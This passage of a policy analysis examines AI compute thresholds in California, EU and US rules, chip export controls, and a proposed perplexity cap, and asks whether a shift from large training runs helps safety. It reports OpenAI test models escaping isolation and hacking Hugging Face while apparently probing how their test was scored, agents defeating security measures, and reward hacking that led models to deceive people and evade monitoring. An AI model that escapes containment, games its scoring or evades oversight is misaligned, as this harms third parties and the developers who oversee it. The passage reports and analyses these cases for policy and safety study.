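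An approval requirement adds the cost of delay, which can be much larger than the cost of paperwork. Suppose a company plans a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and expects it to earn $1 billion in its first year. A month's wait would cost up to $83 million, more than the $54 million the company would lose by stopping at 10^26. A company planning a 10^27 FLOP model that would earn $5 billion in a year would lose about $420 million a month, so stopping at 10^26 would save it money only if the wait lasted nearly five months or longer. Both examples assume that training compute determines which models need approval and that delayed sales are lost rather than postponed.

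The delay would also recur with every model. A company with a compliance department would save as much time as a newcomer by keeping its next model below the threshold. Requiring approval could therefore give large companies a reason to sell many smaller models and only occasionally submit a large one for review.

The SAFE AI Act would make distillation less useful as a way around the rules. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so a large teacher model would face testing even if the developer sold only the models distilled from it. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. A company can't know the cost of that liability when it chooses a model's size, because the cost depends on the damage.

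Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe the draft as a floor that states could build on.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would spare smaller companies its heavier duties. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to produce transparency and incident reports. They would need a safety framework and a yearly audit only if they also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, roughly five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verifier.

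Fines in that version reached $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). A violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. A company that expected to comply would still have little reason to shrink its model.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. The terms also keep changing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from that month that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

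Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. The EU's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). These rules have no compute threshold, so a developer can't avoid them by training a smaller model.

The federal government already reviews some models without a law. President Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary system in which developers give agencies access up to 30 days before release, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes. The order rules out mandatory approval. In practice, the White House "ultimately calls the shots" through executive orders and export controls, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would largely put the current approach into law.

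If they are right, the largest developers already bear some of the burden of an approval system. They may not escape it by training with less compute, because the agencies are also developing a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Five senators complained in August that the oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Developers can't design a model to avoid review if they don't know what triggers it.

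### California's recommendations of November 2026

California may move sooner than Congress. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released proposals for binding safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

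The baseline standards would apply to all AI companies. If the legislature keeps that scope, companies won't avoid them by training smaller models. The independent testing could create a stronger incentive, depending on which models it covers. Under SB 53, a company can finish training before it publishes its transparency report, but testing at every stage could interrupt a run and leave thousands of rented chips idle. At $2 per chip per hour, pausing 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million.

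A shutdown requirement would be hardest on open-weight developers, because a company can switch off a model running on its own computers but not the copies other people have downloaded. If the law required a working shutdown method for models above a threshold, an open-weight developer would have to keep its largest models private or train smaller ones. That would change what it builds, which none of California's current duties is likely to do.

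The proposals are not law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California has already passed two laws that provide part of a system for independent testing. One sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

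## Why were some leading models of 2026 trained below California's threshold?

The most likely reasons are better training methods and cost. In December 2026, Anthropic revealed that most of the models it released that year had used less training compute than California's threshold, and several facts count against the idea that it was avoiding the law. But Anthropic and its rivals keep most of their compute totals secret, so outsiders can't test whether developers tend to stop just short of a threshold. California's law did not cover a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on another company, though compute may not have been the reason.

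### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases considerably less. Some were among the most capable models of their time. Anthropic attributes this to better algorithms.

McCandlish didn't name the models, give their totals or explain how Anthropic counts compute. That could matter a great deal, because counting only pre-training would leave out the reinforcement learning (RL) that California includes. The statement also covers only released models. If Anthropic distilled some of them from larger internal models, the compute used to train those larger models would probably not count under California's rule.

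Four days earlier David Sacks, the investor and former White House adviser, had said that leading models were trained with about 10^27 FLOP, at least ten times as much. Both men could be right if they meant different models. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run yet. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts thought only a few models had exceeded 10^26 FLOP, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to follow soon. Anthropic may since have crossed the threshold with some models, but most of its releases stayed below it.

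Each figure also suits its author's side in the dispute over Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If training a leading model takes 10^27 FLOP, that threshold is a hundred times too low to single out leading models. If 4 × 10^25 FLOP can be enough, the threshold is only a factor of four below what a leading model needs.

The yearly review of SB 53's definitions is meant to keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. If McCandlish is right, the current definition already misses some of those models, whatever Anthropic's motives were.

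### Was Anthropic avoiding the law?

A company that wanted to escape California's duties would have no reason to go far below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose its most profitable model would take 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $147 million to train, and that a model's value rises with the logarithm of its compute. Stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would reduce the company's profit by about $250,000. Stopping at 3 × 10^25 would reduce it by about $79 million, with no further legal benefit. The models that used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP therefore don't look like attempts to avoid the law, though a few others could be just under the threshold.

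Anthropic also had little to gain from keeping a model below California's threshold. If it has trained even one model above the threshold, it already needs a safety framework, and keeping another model below would spare it only a transparency report and the duty to report incidents involving that model. In Europe, Anthropic would still have the heavier systemic-risk duties for any Claude model above 10^25 FLOP.

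Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10^25, which would cover more of its own models. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying the company had advocated the ideas behind its draft bill "for months". Because Anthropic is lobbying for a threshold that would cover more of its models, it is probably not trying to keep them out of the rules.

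However, a low threshold places little burden on a large company if the duties it triggers are light. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety and could prevent stronger regulation later. Anthropic's lobbying is good evidence that the company doesn't mind being covered by light rules, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to strict ones.

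Anthropic's own explanation is plausible. Matching a 10^27 FLOP model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would require a twentyfold gain in efficiency, or about 16 months of progress at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year. Anthropic may also be improving faster than most developers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated the company's AI development. That would help it find better algorithms, although faster development doesn't necessarily reduce the compute used in training runs.

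Saving money would be a strong enough motive to train with less compute, even without any law. A 5 × 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $70 million, compared with $1.4 billion for a 10^27 FLOP run, and the difference is far more than a company is likely to spend on compliance.

Better algorithms explain how Anthropic could build a strong model with less compute, but not why it didn't use them in a larger run to get a stronger one. It may have lacked chips, wanted models that were cheap to run, or expected larger gains from RL than from more pre-training. The law could also have played some part, and a company's account of its own motives isn't enough to rule that out. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, probably before Anthropic settled its plans for many of its 2026 models.

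McCandlish did not say that the company had kept a model below a threshold because of the law. Such a statement from a developer would be the clearest evidence of avoidance. McCandlish was also describing only one company, and other developers may have had different reasons. DeepSeek's models were also below California's threshold in October 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but DeepSeek had far fewer chips than its American rivals.

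### How a bunching test would work

Without such a statement, researchers could look for bunching, as economists do in tax records, where some incomes cluster around the point at which a higher rate begins. They would group models into narrow bands by total training compute and count the models in each band. They would then fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold and use it to predict the counts near it. If developers were avoiding the threshold, there would be more models than predicted just below it and fewer just above.

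Both signs matter, because a surplus of models below the threshold could have another cause. For example, the thresholds are round numbers, which developers might choose as compute budgets anyway. Researchers could check for this by looking at models trained before anyone proposed the threshold.

Suppose the curve predicts four models between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and four between 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^26, but researchers find seven and one. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, at least seven of the eight would fall below it only 3.5% of the time, so this result would be fairly good evidence that developers were avoiding the threshold. With only four models in total, all four would fall below it by chance about 6% of the time, so even the most extreme result would be weak evidence.

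Few models are large enough for such a test. Epoch AI's estimates for some of the best-known ones show no sign of bunching:

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 42% below the EU's threshold |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | About twice the EU's threshold |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 34% below California's threshold |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Five times California's threshold |

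These four models come from different years and are far too few to show a pattern. The estimates are also rough, and those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

Most bunching just below the threshold would not show up even in Epoch AI's most confident estimates, which have a 90% interval of a factor of three either way. Suppose seven developers each trained a model with exactly 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and that the estimation errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On average, only about one of the seven estimates would fall between 8 × 10^25 and the 10^26 threshold, and about three would land above it.

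Secrecy can also bias compute estimates upward, because inferring compute from benchmark scores overestimates it for unusually efficient models. If a Claude model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and was four times as efficient as the models used for comparison, this method would estimate 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly place the model above California's threshold. If Anthropic is right about how efficient its algorithms are, its models are the kind this method is most likely to misclassify.

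A good test would therefore need the developers' own compute totals, and even these could mislead. The EU's 30% margin of error is wider than the bands in the example. If reported totals clustered just below a threshold, companies might have trained smaller models, or they might only have counted the compute for the same models differently. Researchers would need the underlying chip logs and model sizes to tell which had happened.

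### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes days later, and none of these incidents triggered California's law.

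California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). "Threshold" could mean the amount of harm or the amount of compute, and accounts of the incident point to three different explanations.

The best-supported explanation is the law's definition of harm. SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Two involve death or injury, one after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights and the other after a developer loses control of a model. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as a risk that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

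The attack matched the kind of behaviour on the law's list of catastrophic risks, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). But a break-in at one company, with no deaths or injuries, would be very unlikely to do enough damage to count as a catastrophic risk.

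The fourth group covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. The law excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, and presumably did not design the test to make them escape and attack another company. Whether the attack belonged in this group therefore depends on how much deception was involved and how much it raised the risk of catastrophe.

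OpenAI's response suggests another explanation, that the models were still unreleased. In August the company, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to frontier models in training or evaluation. It also wanted developers to monitor these models for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. But none of the four definitions requires a model to have been released, and SB 53 already makes large developers report on the risks of using frontier models internally. Being unfinished could still matter, because a model partway through training might not yet have passed 10^26 FLOP.

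The third explanation, from McCandlish, is the compute threshold itself. He cites a recent review, probably the report that California released on 18 November. If he is right, models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP were able to break into another company's systems, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were building highly capable models under the threshold.

California's proposals don't settle whether the obstacle was the definition of harm or the compute threshold. Newsom ordered the work in September, after AI agents had tried "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security measures, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The resulting report recommends both wider incident reporting, which would help if the definition was the obstacle, and standards for all AI companies, which would help if the threshold was. Carnegie Endowment's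 *Trust but Verify* (2026) likewise calls for California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Lowering the compute threshold alone would not have been enough, because an attack that did too little harm would still have gone unreported unless it fell into the deception category. Changing only the definition of an incident would also have failed if the models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

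Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly and would have required developers to report events that increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. But both bills had the same compute threshold. SB 1047 could have covered the attack if SB 53's narrow definition of harm was the problem, but not if OpenAI's models were below the threshold.

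## What happens when a limit on compute or pre-training binds?

Developers change what they build when filing reports isn't enough to satisfy a limit. American chip export controls have pushed Chinese companies to save compute and memory, and a proposed cap on pre-training would probably redirect progress into reinforcement learning (RL) rather than stop it. Neither works quite like a compute threshold, because a chip shortage restricts all of a company's computing, while the proposed cap would restrict only one stage of training.

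### Chips designed to fit a rule

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Ansari explains that the rules use performance thresholds to define which chips they cover, much as the AI laws use thresholds to define which models they cover. Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that it could no longer export its A100 and H100 chips to mainland China, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025). Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers, a version of the H100 with slower connections to other chips. The government extended the ban to the H800 in October 2023 and to the H20, its weaker successor, in April 2025.

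Nvidia redesigned a chip to fall below a technical limit, and did so again when the limit changed, which is the behaviour that critics of compute thresholds predict from AI developers. But Nvidia stood to lose all its Chinese sales of any chip above the limit, whereas an AI developer that crosses a compute threshold can still sell its model.

### How DeepSeek saved compute and memory

DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. According to V3's technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and had chips exchange data while they calculated, which reduced delays from the H800's slow connections. V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, not counting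 earlier experiments.

Memory matters as much as arithmetic when people use the model. To avoid repeating work, a model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written. This KV cache grows with the text and limits how many users a chip can serve. V3 compresses it, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two stronger forms of compression. With a million tokens of text, the smaller V4 model needs 10% of the operations per token and 7% of the KV cache that V3.2 needed, partly because it also uses fewer parameters.

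DeepSeek has described chips as its main constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the embargo on high-end chips was the problem, and that money never had been. The company's December 2025 report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge to having less training compute than leading rivals, and says the company plans to scale up pre-training.

DeepSeek became much more efficient between V3 and V4, but it also nearly tripled its pre-training compute. The larger V4 model uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

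### Did the controls cause the efficiency?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that hardware limits forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficient methods. It also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But the response of chip companies doesn't show how an AI developer would react to having fewer chips.

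Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed in a January 2025 essay, arguing that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected from the steady fall in training costs across the industry. Amodei supports export controls, so he had a reason to play down the idea that they had backfired. But other evidence supports his view. American developers have also improved their efficiency quickly without a ban on buying chips, and Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

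The export controls very probably caused DeepSeek's effort to hide delays from slow connections between chips, because Nvidia had slowed those connections in the H800 to comply with the controls. Using few parameters per token and compressing the KV cache, by contrast, save money on any chip, so a company that competes on price would want both anyway. The controls may have made DeepSeek pursue these methods harder or sooner, but nobody can observe what it would have built with unlimited H100s.

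### Chinese developers in 2026

The limit has tightened. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, reports that on 16 November 2026 the United States announced rules to stop overseas data centres from using advanced chips to provide computing power to companies headquartered in China. American developers are also making distillation harder, so Chinese companies are losing two ways around the compute shortage. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both as tactics they had long relied on.

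Tencent said in November that its next model would be late and that development would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Alibaba expects its cloud growth to slow over the coming year and not return to its previous pace until 2028. DeepSeek reportedly set daily limits for free users and cut off their long conversations. These delays and limits suggest that efficiency gains cannot fully replace chips.

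The shortage would have been worse if the controls had worked as intended. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total still reached China. That is about a million chips, assuming 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the servers and cooling. Chinese developers' efficiency is therefore a response to a limit that was partly evaded, and it doesn't show how well they would have done under a complete one.

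Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag competitors by up to nine months. That would be only slightly longer than the eight-month lag that US government testers estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. Experts told AFP in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) that the tighter rules may take time to affect new models and also give China more reason to make its own advanced chips.

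### Why a shortage differs from a threshold

A company with too few chips has to divide them among training, experiments and customers. Longer reasoning for each user leaves less compute for training the next model, which is why DeepSeek restricts long conversations. A training-compute threshold instead encourages longer reasoning, because inference doesn't count toward it.

The two limits also affect efficiency research differently. Finding a more efficient training method takes many experiments. A chip shortage makes such a method more valuable but leaves fewer chips for the experiments. A threshold does not restrict these experiments, so if it ever became as hard to cross as an export ban, it could cause a larger shift toward efficiency research than the chip shortage has.

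A shortage of chips also gives a company no reason to stop at a particular amount of compute. DeepSeek's larger V4 model used an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but DeepSeek probably wasn't aiming to stay under it. The estimate covers only pre-training. If RL added another 3.75%, the lower of the two published estimates for R1-Zero, the total would be just over 10^25. A company trying to stay below the threshold would probably have left more room for RL, and a shortage of chips is enough to explain why the model wasn't larger.

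### A proposed limit on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a limit that developers could not satisfy by training more efficiently. He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a pre-trained model predicts text it has not seen.

If p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, then:

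loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI reports its models' loss, which it calls log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2.

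Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be finding a replacement for today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

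The limit could bind soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra. Its best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November and would reach 0.70 two and a half months later at the same rate.

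Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit restricts how well a model can predict text after pre-training, regardless of how much compute the training used. A developer who finds a method that needs half as much compute can use it to reach the limit but not to go past it. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a better basis for a limit than compute because efficiency gains account for so much of recent progress.

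### Kaplan's paired models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but listed three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss does not capture what a model learns from RL.

He compared the losses of past models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures:

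| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so Claude's lower numbers don't mean it predicts text better than GPT, but models from the same company can be compared. OpenAI's reasoning models gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, and the Sonnet models gained 10.5. A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

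If o1 and o3 were both built on GPT-4o, as SemiAnalysis reported, we would expect near-equal losses. The comparison therefore isolates the combined effect of everything added after pre-training fairly well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the reasoning models also use more inference.

OpenAI's record over a longer period supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that its pre-training loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. A perplexity limit set at about GPT-4's level in 2023 would have done little to slow that progress.

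### Ways to make a model look weaker

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers could raise a model's measured loss without making the model worse after RL. They could, for instance, change how they reduce the learning rate at the end of pre-training, or train toward an objective other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company would give up almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

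Even honestly reported losses can be hard to compare, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a 25% chance, for a loss of 1.39. If another model splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, its average loss per token is 0.69, although it predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens. Measuring loss per character instead would fix this particular problem.

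Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. A model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think auditors would catch something so blatant (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Auditors could inspect the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. But Larsen and colleagues accept that it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

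### A push toward RL

The third drawback is that a cap on pre-training would lead developers to use smaller base models and much heavier RL, which would be a real change in research direction. Kaplan also expects some developers to move ordinary next-token training into the RL stage. That would change the accounting rather than the research, because the model would learn much the same things after its loss had been measured.

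Kaplan thinks heavy RL may be the more dangerous approach. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. He calls this evidence preliminary because Fable was also the best at recognising tests.

Larsen and colleagues expect companies to keep finding better pre-training methods under a limit and save them until somebody lifts or breaks it, at which point progress could jump suddenly. They still favour a cap because slower progress now would leave more time for safety work. But they think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

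### Ivanov's estimate

How much a cap would slow progress depends on how fast models improve without better pre-training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that rate from 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Because the weights were open, Ivanov could measure each base model's loss directly on web text, code and other material published after the models' training data ended. He adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens.

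He then fitted this equation:

capability = a + b × loss + c × release date

The capability score is the model's result on the Epoch Capabilities Index after post-training. The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models whose base models have the same loss, is estimated at 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so models with the same base-model loss improved 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). For scale, Epoch AI scores the first GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.

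If the result applied to the whole industry, a perplexity cap would roughly halve the rate of progress. A 10-point gain that now takes nine months would take about 17 months, with an interval of 12 to 26 months.

The equation explains 90% of the variation in the 19 models' scores, and the choice of text made little difference. That answers one objection to OpenAI's figures, which is that they come only from code. It is harder to tell whether the past rate would continue under a cap. Companies would move people and chips from pre-training to post-training, so models might improve faster at a fixed perplexity than they did before. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over to closed models, especially under a cap.

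Early reasoning models are a reason to think 52% may be too low. Going from GPT-4o to o3 added 22 points in about 11 months, faster than the frontier as a whole usually improves, while loss barely changed. Ivanov's data miss that jump because they cover only reasoning models released after the first ones. A comparable invention in post-training could outweigh the effect of a cap.

Distillation could bias the estimate the other way. Many open-weight developers train on answers from leading closed models, which were also improving through better pre-training. If a cap limited the closed models too, open-weight models would gain less from distillation. Ivanov's equation counts that gain as progress at a fixed perplexity, even though some of it came from the closed models' pre-training.

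### From binding limits to reporting duties

Kaplan's argument about RL doesn't directly apply to the EU and American compute thresholds, which count the developer's own RL. These thresholds would more likely push a developer toward inference or distillation. Kaplan also predicts that a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, if it had enough compute for experiments and synthetic data.

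Nvidia and DeepSeek had far more reason to change their plans than a company that only has to write a safety framework and report incidents. Ivanov's figures give a rough idea of how burdensome a rule would have to be to have a similar effect. A developer that held its base models at a fixed perplexity would fall almost six months further behind the open-weight frontier every year. One that stayed below a compute threshold would lose less ground, because better methods could still improve its pre-training. Few companies would accept falling even three months further behind each year to avoid reporting duties, but some might if they otherwise had to wait several months for approval of each new model.

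## Is a shift away from large training runs good or bad for safety?

Whether the shift makes AI safer depends mostly on what outsiders can see. Reasoning models write out steps that people can check, and abilities that need heavy inference are expensive at first. But more efficient training spreads abilities to more developers, reinforcement learning (RL) can teach models to cheat, and new abilities can appear without a large training run as a warning. If regulators watch only training compute, the shift probably does more harm than good, whatever caused it.

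### Who gains from cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year, which helps the biggest spenders too.

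Both effects come from the same improvements, so the leaders usually stay ahead. In Pilz and colleagues' model, a company with a huge budget discovers a new ability first, followed by a mid-sized company and then an individual. If the ability is dangerous, governments have the time in between to prepare.

The length of that warning depends on how much more the leader spends than the follower. If training methods improve threefold a year and chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, the cost of a given ability falls 4.2-fold a year. A follower with a fixed budget one-hundredth of the leader's would then reach the same ability 3.2 years later. With one-tenth of the leader's budget, it would take 1.6 years. If methods instead improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the delays would be about 21 months and 10 months.

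A leader that cut its spending on a training run from $1.4 billion to $140 million would therefore halve the warning time if followers could use the same methods. Followers often can't at first, because leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods, which now spread mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs and independent discovery. Even so, distillation and open weights can shorten the warning time to a few months.

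Which effect matters more depends on the danger. In hacking, a leader with a better model can find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them, so the performance effect offers some protection if users install the fixes in time. Biology may favour the attacker. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. Once a model is good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, a better model elsewhere may be little help, in which case the access effect matters more.

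The effect on safety also depends on why a leading developer shifts away from large runs. If it puts the compute it saves into a larger run, it keeps its lead. If it stops at a compute threshold, followers can catch up, although the dangerous ability may also take longer to appear.

Some dangerous AI tools can be built without a large training run. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Similar tools could help people develop biological weapons, and regulators would miss these tools if they watched only the biggest developers of general-purpose models.

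### Training that rewards cheating

RL rewards whatever scores well, whether the model did the task or exploited a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model that has to make a program pass its tests might exit the tests early so that they appear to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. Pre-training gives a model much less to exploit, because the text it has to predict already exists.

In November 2025, Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, including in situations they had not trained on, according to *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026). A company that does more RL also has to design more training tasks correctly. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the simulated settings in which its models practise, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents (Kaplan's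 post, as reported in 凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

This gives some support to Kaplan's warning about pushing developers toward RL. The July attack on Hugging Face fits the same pattern, since METR found that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. But that aim doesn't prove that RL caused the attack.

Other stages of training may also matter more than the argument against RL suggests. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* identifies supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, as an especially effective stage for improving the safety of Google's Gemini models. A developer could therefore use a lot of RL and still shape behaviour through supervised fine-tuning, though that may not be enough if later RL rewards the opposite behaviour.

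Researchers are at an early stage of measuring RL's effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures during RL make a trait more or less common. According to the paper, qualitative arguments currently dominate this discussion. If developers could trace cheating to particular pressures, they might be able to remove those pressures and keep the rest of the training.

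### Google's training accident

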